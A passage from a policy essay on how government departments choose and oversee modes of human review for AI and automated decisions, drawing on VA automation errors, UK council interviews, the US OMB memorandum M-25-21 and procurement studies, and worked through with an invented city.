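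His assurance covers the decision stage, but software shapes the file before the employee sees it. A tool called Automated Decision Support collects a veteran's records, summarises them, and determines whether the file is ready for a decision or needs another medical examination. Reporters at Arizona State University's Howard Center examined what happened after the VA introduced the tool in December 2021. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* carries their findings:

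| | Fiscal year 2021 | Fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in gathering evidence | More than 66,000 | More than 329,000 |
| Share of reviewed decisions that reviewers sent back | About 23% | 35% |

The VA denies that the tool causes errors. Its press secretary said that reviewers find more of them because four times as many veterans appealed through this kind of review in 2026 as in 2020. The growth in appeals could explain much of the rise. If reviews had quadrupled since 2021 and errors per review had stayed the same, 66,000 errors would have become 264,000. But that growth doesn't explain why reviewers send back a larger share of decisions.

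The figures don't separate human errors from automated ones, so they can't show that the tool is to blame. Staff cuts may also have contributed. Representative Nikki Budzinski told the hearing that the VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. Individual cases show how the tool can mislead the person who decides. In one 2025 appeal, the review board found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the veteran's service treatment records. The VA had refused the veteran's asthma claim without arranging an asthma examination.

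The VA let software decide claims for survivors' benefits. *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a system that took data from death certificates and applications, applied coded rules, and generated decisions and award letters. The VA's inspector general found that the system had wrongly approved at least $2.7 million between September 2023 and August 2024. It approved $22,692 for one family after two days because it had treated pulmonary hypertension as ordinary hypertension, a different condition.

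WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) reports errors in 8,000 of 8,100 automated decisions. The errors were in letters that left out findings required by law or did not properly summarise the evidence. The headline exaggerates these faults, which are serious but don't mean that 98% of families received the wrong result. The inspector general's report found no wrongful refusals but warned that there might be some.

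Officials in the benefits branch make mistakes too. According to FedScoop's *VA OIG*, nearly 10,000 of their overrides of the disability rating software between April and September 2024 were unwarranted or poorly justified. They had no written guidance on what a justification should include, and nobody regularly told them whether their overrides were right. The report attributes just over $67,000 in wrong payments to a dozen overrides. Others led to unnecessary re-examinations, which some veterans find frightening. Anyone who cites the survivors' system as a reason to keep people in charge has to explain how to prevent these mistakes.

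### National policy and a near miss in Britain

In the UK, national government urges public bodies to pilot and expand AI rapidly, while local councils deliver most of the services and answer for them. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from the voluntary sector about this between June and August 2025. They focused particularly on services for children with special educational needs and disabilities.

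One participant described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different", and she noticed because she read it. If she hadn't, the person she was helping might have received the wrong care plan. The story is second-hand, and nobody counted how many other summaries were right or how many mistakes went unnoticed. Still, it shows why a council should not treat summaries as just clerical work. A rule requiring human review only when AI recommends a care plan would not have covered this summary.

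Another participant opposed using AI for decisions that affect benefit payments or claims, at least for now. But several thought doing nothing was the bigger risk, because staff without an approved tool paste sensitive case notes into public chatbots. One pointed out that a council can monitor bias in an AI tool but can't directly observe it in a person's thinking. The participants were recruited through professional networks and referrals, so their answers can't show how many councils hold each view.

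Lyu and colleagues also report that councils differ widely in their capacity to check AI. In one participant's words, "doing best practice is only for councils with a certain amount of capacity". Two councils that handle identical cases might choose different modes because only one employs someone who can test the software.

### Testing the explanations

*Stakes.* Departments might keep people involved where mistakes do the most harm. This explains what officials say about AI, such as Saini's "benign decisions" and the British reluctance to automate benefit claims, better than it explains what the VA did. An employee there must decide even a small disability claim, while software could award a bereaved family more than $20,000. A wrongful grant usually does less harm than a wrongful refusal, but a family that has to give up a benefit it relies on can still suffer badly.

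Case volume alone doesn't determine which arrangement a department wants. Saini mentioned about 500,000 inspections a year and called people the "limiting factor". If an official spent ten minutes on each inspection, reviewing them all would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 50 full-time employees at 1,650 hours a year. Checking each of the roughly 7 million drivers once a year at the same pace would take about 700 employees. So Transportation's "no option" means that it lacks these employees or would rather spend the money elsewhere. The VA, by comparison, has 600,000 pending disability claims and says that an employee decides every one.

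Saini's example is persuasive partly because an agency can easily withdraw a mistaken request for documents. A survivor's grant is harder to reverse than it looks. Claire Hillan Sosa, a disability lawyer, told WHQR that the VA may try to withdraw benefits it granted by mistake and that families have limited time to request a hearing. She also said that a claim stays open if the refusal letter lacks a legally required element, but this helps only families who know it. Whether an office can undo a mistake therefore depends on the appeal rules and on what the applicant knows and can afford in the meantime.

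*Legal basis.* British law requires councils to treat each child with special needs individually, so a children's service, unlike a parking office, has a legal reason to limit standardised text. One practitioner told Lyu and colleagues that parents fear "all the plans will start looking the same". The VA faces a different legal limit, because even a letter announcing a correct grant must include the required findings and evidence. The law can justify a different arrangement, but the department should be able to name the provision, since some departments may cite the law for what is only a preference.

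*Staffing.* Rojas openly cited staffing when he said that government no longer has the resources to keep people in the loop. Budzinski drew the opposite conclusion from staff cuts, arguing that "letting the computer do the work" can't make up for missing examiners. She said that VA examiners feel like unpaid software testers because they must handle wrong output while meeting production standards. If so, automation can add work for the remaining staff.

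Shorey (2025), in *AI and Government Workers*, describes the same pressure in American states and cities, where vacancies and declining funds make automation attractive. She recounts how Indiana replaced caseworkers' interviews with online forms and a call centre. Refusals rose by 50%, and the remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes. Indiana made these changes before current AI existed, so the case is better evidence about the effects of removing experienced staff than about the accuracy of today's systems.

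*Professional identity.* *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) draws on 16 interviews in medicine, law, journalism, and public health and welfare. Many participants trusted their own expertise over an AI's recommendation, especially when a case called for nuanced judgement. Sometimes this protects useful knowledge, as when a caseworker remembers that a family has just moved. It can also protect status, and an official may not know which of the two she is defending. In Kawakami and colleagues' interviews, frontline workers had practical objections that their leaders had missed, which is a reason not to assume that officials are defending their status.

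Concern about blame could make a department want a human signature on AI-assisted decisions. Phogat compared using AI to giving a child a gun, since whoever hands it over remains responsible. A participant from public health and welfare told Yu and Talwalkar that an algorithm's mistake is harder to explain than a person's. Some participants in a study by Kawakami and colleagues feared that lawyers would use a tool's output in court for or against the agency.

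But fear of blame can also make officials defer to the AI, as it did in Poland's job centres. Lyu and colleagues report a "liability mismatch" in which the person formally responsible for overseeing AI lacks the authority or ability to act. That person might want more human review, or might want the AI to decide so that nobody can blame her. Her fear of blame doesn't show which arrangement treats applicants better.

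### Which differences to respect

The city could ask each department for evidence suited to its reason:

| Reason | Should the rule allow a different mode? | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake does serious harm | Yes | Estimated wrongful grants and refusals, and the harm each does |
| Nobody can correct a mistake in time | Yes | How long a correction takes and what the applicant loses meanwhile |
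| The law requires individual judgement | Yes | The provision |
| There are too many cases | Where delay does more harm than the extra mistakes | Waiting times and error rates under each mode |
| There are too few staff | Temporarily, on the same condition | The vacancies and a date for reviewing the arrangement |
| The work needs professional judgement | Where officials know things the AI doesn't | A sample in which officials decide more accurately |
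| Someone fears blame | No | None; the city should settle who is responsible |
| The department has always worked this way | No | None |

The rows on volume and staffing are the hardest to apply because waiting also harms applicants. A VA official told MeriTalk's audience that AI and automation had cut the time for a veteran's pension claim from about 160 days to under 60. For someone who can't pay the rent, those 100 days may matter more than a small rise in mistakes, so a short-staffed office can have a good reason to use more AI. That reason disappears once the office fills its posts, but managers may not review the arrangement unless the rule requires them to.

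Habit is harder to spot because a department may describe it as a preference. Leon, Eslami and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchasing in seven US cities and found that purchasing practices shaped by decades-old laws and norms determine which AI a city buys and who has power over it. A department may therefore defend a mode that it never chose and that came with the product. In one city that Kawakami and colleagues studied, a council member noticed that a system for rating road conditions was directing investment to wealthy neighbourhoods. The vendor refused to explain why, calling the information proprietary. Without that information, officials couldn't have overseen the scores properly, whatever mode they preferred.

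Managers' attitudes matter as well. The polling company Gallup reports a strong association between managers' support for AI and its routine use in public bodies. This doesn't show that their support increases use, since managers may support AI more where it works well. The city could check by comparing departments that do similar work under managers with different views.

It could also ask each department what it would want if it had enough staff and somebody else took the blame for mistakes. If child protection still wanted a caseworker to read every report first, the reason would probably be the nature of the work. If the restaurant inspectorate now wanted more inspectors and less AI, its original preference would have been mostly about money.

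Suppose Mrs Brandt also applies to the city's housing department for help with her rent arrears. The department uses the same payroll register and has a similar hardship clause, but it has lost five of its twelve officials and now wants the AI to issue refusals. An official would ring the hotel about her hardship payment, while the housing department would refuse her on the outdated figure of €1,620. Her tenancy is equally at risk in both cases, which would be treated differently only because the housing department is short of staff.

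## Keeping rules consistent across departments

Filling the housing department's vacancies would get Mrs Brandt an official there, but the city's rules could still differ between departments. Suppose housing officials now check every application. In the benefits department, which includes the hardship office, the law lets the AI decide clear cases, and the AI defers 40% of all cases to officials. The fines office reduces parking fines for people on low incomes. Its AI decides each request, and an official reviews a random 2% afterwards.

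All three departments use the payroll register. One month it holds outdated incomes for 100 residents, each of whom has a case in every department. Officials see about 100 of these cases in housing, 40 in benefits and 2 in fines, yet each department can truthfully claim to have human oversight.

The figure of 40 is probably too high, because an outdated payroll record can look clear to the AI. The fines sample is random, so it doesn't have this weakness, but the official sees the case only after the letter has gone out.

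If each department has 100 wrong incomes and officials catch 40% of those they see, the housing office corrects 40, the benefits office at most 16, and the fines office probably one or none. The chance that the fines office finds none is 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%, and it could then conclude from its sample that nothing was wrong.

The housing department, however, is almost certain to notice the fault. If it had to warn the other two departments, they could search their own files for it. Sharing that correction would help the 100 residents with less work than making every department use the same mode.

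### Three ways to set the rules

The city could prescribe one mode for every department, set the mode by level of risk, or set a common minimum and let departments exceed it if they give reasons.

To compare the time spent on reviews, assume that housing handles 4,000 cases a year, benefits 10,000 and fines 50,000, and that each review takes ten minutes. The only rule in the common minimum here is that an official must review a case before the decision if a register conflicts with what the resident has declared. Suppose 5% of cases contain such a conflict, and that 70 of the 100 residents have declared their current income.

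| Arrangement | Hours of review a year | Seen in housing | Seen in benefits | Seen in fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departments choose freely | 1,500 | 100 | 40 | 2 |
| An official decides every case | 10,667 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mode by risk, with only fines rated low | 2,500 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| Common minimum | 1,967 | 100 | 70 or more | 70 or more |

*One mode for all* is the easiest rule to explain to a resident and to audit. Having officials decide everything would take about 9,200 extra hours, the work of five or six people, and nearly 90% of that time would go to parking fines. If the city hired nobody, each case would get 84 seconds, including the housing cases that now get ten minutes. Letting the AI decide everything would be cheaper, but it would remove officials from the hardship-clause cases, where they are more accurate than the AI.

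Setting the mode by risk lets the city use officials' time where mistakes usually do the most harm. However, the city rates types of decision, while the harm depends on the person affected. Most drivers can afford to be overcharged for a parking fine, but someone earning €900 a month may not be able to. Departments also have a reason to argue for a low rating if a high one brings extra work.

A common minimum lets departments differ when they have good reasons, and its conflict rule finds many of the wrong records with little extra work. The rule misses the 30 residents who declared nothing, so the city would still need the duty to share corrections. If half of all cases contained a conflict, the rule would take nearly 4,700 extra hours instead of 467. Someone outside the departments must read their reasons for differing and reject the bad ones, because otherwise any department could differ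 as it liked by filling in a form.

### The American memorandum

The US federal government combines risk levels with a common minimum. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues management rules to federal agencies, set out this approach in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually known as M-25-21.

A use of AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. The memorandum lists purposes for which AI is presumed to be high-impact, including deciding on benefits and loans and detecting fraud in government services. An agency may conclude that a listed use is not high-impact, but an official must explain why in writing to the agency's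 chief AI officer. Human oversight of the decision alone does not exempt a use from the category.

For high-impact uses, agencies must:

- test the system before deployment;
- assess its impact, with a review by someone who did not help develop it;
- monitor its performance and any harm it does;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
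- give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

None of these practices requires a particular mode of oversight. One agency could have an employee decide every claim while another reviewed only a sample, as long as each could show that its oversight suited its use of AI.

An agency must stop a high-impact use that does not follow the minimum practices, unless an exception applies. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must make this decision personally, confirm each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers and of their decisions that listed uses are not high-impact. Small, temporary pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if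 the chief AI officer certifies them, but agencies should still follow them where they can. Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year.

Agencies can be stricter than OMB requires. The National Law Review reports that the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

The minimum set by OMB's guidance has gaps. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, convened a panel of experts who identified ten privacy challenges. The guidance fully addressed two and partly addressed the other eight, according to Collins (2026) in *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*.

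The memorandum also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Department of Veterans Affairs' system for survivors' benefits applied coded rules, so it may fall outside M-25-21 even though it decided claims on its own. A city can avoid this gap by applying its minimum to any software that affects a decision, whether or not it counts as AI.

### What US agencies did

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring their high-impact uses up to the minimum. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on 28 agencies that FedScoop questioned. Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or returned them to an earlier phase. NASA had not finished the independent review of its only high-impact use. Five large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither posted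 an updated inventory nor answered the questions.

Transportation was one of the five. A few months earlier, it had described one of the more elaborate procedures, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*. A committee advises its chief AI officer on effects on rights and safety, and staff must use a central registry that tracks risk ratings and waivers. The missing update left outsiders unable to check whether this procedure was working, though it doesn't prove that the procedure failed internally.

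Some agencies escaped the duties attached to a system by reclassifying it. The Department of Energy reclassified two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with a records management system. Both changes may be right, since an office assistant is seldom a principal basis for a decision. But the agencies made them around the deadline, which is a good reason to read their justifications closely. Energy also reported one of the few waivers in use, which excused a document search tool from independent review even though the department had not rated the tool high-impact.

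Across the government, agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and rated 12% of them high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They decided that another 110 were not high-impact, even though these were on the list of uses presumed to be so. That is about one for every four they rated high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, said many agencies justified this by arguing that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a test she considers extremely narrow.

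Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, would ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test is easier to apply, but it would also cover a spellchecker used on refusal letters, so a city that adopted it would need a second test to exclude trivial uses. The city could start by asking how often the decision follows the AI's output, which is the question behind the SCHUFA ruling.

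The EPA's inventory shows how these words affect which AI uses count as high-impact. According to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), the agency's only deployed high-impact use helps choose which producers of hazardous waste to inspect. A pilot that summarises public comments and drafts replies is not classed as high-impact, because the EPA says it is not the principal basis for decisions. But if the summary leaves out an objection and no official reads the original comment, the objection can't affect the decision.

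In September 2026, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) disputed managers' rating of a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, although it might flag loans as fraudulent, but the inspector general thought it was.

OMB's presumed list includes both loans and fraud detection, which supports the inspector general's position. The managers could reply that investigators would make the actual decisions, but that would not explain why the pilot was missing from the agency's inventory. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* notes that agencies must list pilots too. The SBA had used machine learning since at least 2021 but did not publish its first inventory until March 2026. It had not yet convened its AI governance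 board, which could have helped to settle the question before managers and an outside auditor argued over it. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

Even complete inventories are hard to compare. NASA's inventory grew from 18 AI uses to 425 in a year, mostly because the agency began to include research projects. If a city counts AI systems per department, the differences might reflect how each department fills in the inventory form more than how much AI it uses.

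### Reviews that change little

The Australian state of New South Wales has a single review process for its government's AI projects, the AI Assurance Framework. It requires departments to evaluate projects against common ethical principles, with questions on public benefit, privacy and security. According to *Mapping AI’s role in NSW governance* (2025), the framework exempts commercial AI tools that a department uses without customising them. A department could therefore have to review a small model it had adapted but not a far more capable chatbot it used as sold.

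The Australian study relies on public documents, partly because government workers the researcher contacted did not know about the framework or felt uncomfortable discussing it. This suggests that a state-wide rule may not reach the staff who are supposed to follow it, although these contacts were not a survey.

Organisations can also follow the same rule with different results. *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 empirical studies to find out why. Where regulation was strong and staff had the capacity, audits supported accountability and fairness. In a fragmented organisation, an audit made the system more transparent to outsiders but did not make anyone more accountable. Impact assessments helped during design, but the gains faded once the system was in use and staff put documentation ahead of action. These patterns are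 tentative because only three studies covered audits and three covered impact assessments.

In the invented city, the housing, benefits and fines departments could all complete the same assessment and identify the payroll register as a risk. Residents would benefit only where a department then changed how it handled conflicting income figures.

*Competences and governance practices for artificial intelligence in the public sector* (Medaglia, Mikalef and Tangi, 2024) draws on case studies of seven European public bodies, earlier research and an expert workshop. It identifies 34 practices for governing AI, of which fourteen are procedural, twelve structural and eight relational. These counts don't measure which practices work best, but they are a reminder that a city must arrange more than forms, including how its departments and reviewers deal with each other.

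### Six German agencies

*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) found that those relations were often poor in the agencies it studied, based on interviews with six German officials: three federal, two state and one municipal.

Well-established oversight of digital projects generally existed only where the law required it. Separate units or individuals handled data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and could veto a project. A project team approached them when the project changed, such as when it started to use a new kind of data or moved from a prototype to wider use. Oversight largely stopped once the team had approval.

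Interviewees often described relations between project teams and these units as adversarial. Approval could take several rounds of changes, and some teams reduced a project's scope before asking for approval. Schmitz and colleagues report that interviewees called this "self-censorship". A team that drops an unnecessary data source before the data protection officer sees the plan may have done exactly what the rule intended, even though the term suggests a loss.

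Some interviewees had worked in arrangements that brought the two sides together, such as steering teams that included the compliance specialists from the start. They reported more successful projects and smoother oversight.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that a central body should coordinate oversight while the departments that use AI carry out much of it. In the invented city, a central team would maintain the common minimum, run the seeded tests and pass on reports of faults in shared data. Trained staff in each department would watch its system every day and be able to stop it. M-25-21 divides the work similarly. Each agency has a chief AI officer, but officials "at the lowest appropriate level" identify and accept the risks of particular uses.

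A department could end up supervising itself, which is risky because its staff may have deadlines to meet and the system they oversee also influences their judgement. Schmitz and colleagues therefore keep some oversight at the centre. The city could let both the department and the central team suspend a system.

The evidence for this division of duties is thin. The first author recruited the six interviewees through a course on AI in the public sector that he coordinated, so they were probably more interested in AI than most officials. The study also did not measure whether residents received better decisions under any arrangement. Its account of one-off approvals is still useful, because an office can easily check whether anyone has looked at a system since it was approved.

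### Agents that cross departmental lines

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and chooses which tools and databases to use. The benefits department might ask an agent to complete Mrs Brandt's file. The agent finds €1,620 in the payroll register, writes it into the city's shared resident record and marks her income as verified. The fines system then refuses her a reduction. A housing official opens the same record, sees the word "verified" and has less reason to ring the hotel.

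The entry made by the benefits department's agent decided a case in the fines department and influenced one in housing, though neither department had approved the agent. The benefits department would say that its agent had only gathered facts. Housing still checks every application, but it now relies on the agent's work, which nobody has reviewed, to do so.

Agents also act too often for one-off approvals. If an agent takes 12 steps on each of 10,000 files a year, it takes 120,000 steps. If 1% of them raise a question for another department, that makes 1,200 questions, or more than five every working day. A data protection officer used to reviewing a few projects a month can't answer them all. For this reason, Schmitz and colleagues expect staff in the departments to do more of the monitoring. They warn that these staff rarely have the time or the technical knowledge, so the tools should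 describe an agent's actions in terms of the case.

Their argument is a forecast, because the interviews covered how the agencies already supervised digital projects and did not follow an agent at work across several departments. But projects that involved several departments already caused disputes over who was responsible, and an agent that works across departments on every file is unlikely to reduce them.

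The city could limit the problem with four rules:

- One department owns each agent and can switch it off.
- An agent may read another department's records but may not change them without that department's consent.
- Every entry shows where it came from and whether a person checked it.
- If an agent's action affects another department's decision, that department's mode applies to the action.

These rules would use up some of the time that agents save. They also depend on complete logs, which older software may not provide. Where the log has gaps, an official should handle the step.

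### Purchases that escape review

A department can avoid the common minimum without breaking a rule if it buys AI in a way that nobody reviews. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) gives a full account of the interviews with purchasing staff in seven US cities.

In many of these cities, employees can buy anything below a set price with a city purchasing card. A procurement director explained that the limits use price to measure risk. Price is a poor measure of risk for AI, because a free chatbot can draft a refusal as easily as an expensive system can. One city paid $5 for a pilot of generative AI, and AI companies have offered federal agencies their models for $1 or less.

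Departments can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated, often without adding their own terms. Vendors and foundations sometimes donate AI, in which case there may be no tender. In one city, departments such as the police and schools could buy technology without consulting IT staff. Another city required every employee to request an IT review before buying software.

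When a company offers AI to a federal agency, the agency sometimes adopts it before defining a need for it, according to *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report* (Collins, 2026). An agency that buys AI this way may find it hard to say which decision stage the system is for, let alone which mode suits it.

Three of the seven cities had set up an AI review separate from the formal purchasing process, so it could include free and cheap tools. One city built the review into a central purchasing system and was fairly confident that it caught every AI purchase. The interviews don't show how many tools reviews missed elsewhere, and the sample leaned towards large cities. Smaller cities may have fewer people to review tools.

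Cities had to sign a contract before they could use systems that a vendor kept behind a paywall, and employees in several cities regretted the terms after harm appeared. Before signing, the invented city could ask for a trial on files that its expert panel has already decided, and for the right to leave the contract if the system fails.

### Tools that staff bring in themselves

Free tools may not appear in any purchasing system. If a housing official pastes Mrs Brandt's file into a public chatbot and asks whether her hardship is serious, the city's records will show that the official decided alone, even though an AI influenced the decision. Nobody will have tested the chatbot or recorded which version the official used. An official who did the same at the appeal stage would defeat the purpose of having a second person review the case without AI.

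In *Bridging the Governance-Practice Gap*, Jonathan, Kuika Watat and colleagues (2026) found this kind of "shadow AI" through 16 interviews at different levels of a Kenyan public organisation. Staff began using generative AI on their own initiative, and the practice became widespread while formal controls lagged behind. Managers gradually responded with closer human oversight and informal guidance, and people remained accountable for the work throughout.

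Evidence from a single organisation can't show how common unapproved use is, although British interviewees also described staff pasting case notes into public chatbots. Informal guidance is a sensible first response, but two managers may give different advice. In the invented city, one might tell a housing official that she may use a chatbot to summarise a letter, while the other tells her colleague in benefits that she may not.

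A ban on chatbots is hard to enforce when anyone can open one on a phone. The city would probably learn more by providing an approved tool and asking officials to note in the file when AI helped and for what. It should not punish them for honest entries. It should also apply the common minimum based on what officials use a tool for, since an exemption for unmodified commercial products, like the one in New South Wales, would leave these chatbots out.

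### One page for each system

The city needs a way to turn its common minimum into procedures that departments can follow and auditors can check. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler (2025) calls tools that turn general principles into procedures "intermediate instruments". A one-page record for each system could be one.

OMB memorandum M-25-21 already requires most of what the record should contain. An impact assessment must state the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects, its costs and when the agency will reassess it. It must also include the independent reviewer's comments and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. The record should add the decision stages and the mode used at each, which OMB does not require.

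For hardship payments in the invented city, the page might read:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| System and owner | Version 4 of the hardship AI; the head of benefits signs for the risk |
| Stages and modes | Selection: AI-led. Gathering facts: shared. Decision: the AI decides clear cases; an official decides the other 40% and every case with conflicting incomes. Appeal: a second official, without AI |
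| Legal basis | The provision that authorises automated decisions |
| Reasons | The AI is right in 95% of the cases it keeps. In those it passes on, officials are right in 78% and the AI would be right in 70% |
| Shared data and known faults | Payroll register, also used by housing and fines; out of date when working hours change |
| Reviewer | A named official outside benefits who did not help build the system and can suspend it |
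| Tests | Seeded cases twice a year; officials caught 35 of the last 100. A full check of 400 AI decisions each quarter |
| Stopping rule | Officials take the decisions back if checks overturn more than 3% |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the version, the data or the law changes |

The detailed test results belong in a separate file. The city should publish the page, apart from anything that would help people commit fraud, so that Mrs Brandt or her adviser can see whether an official should have read her landlord's letter. The housing and fines departments would fill in the same page, and the central team could compare the three.

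The page also makes contradictions easier to spot. If the AI is right in 95% of the cases it keeps, accurate checks of 400 decisions should overturn about 20, but the stopping rule allows only 12. The head of benefits must either justify a higher limit or pass more of these cases to officials before she signs.
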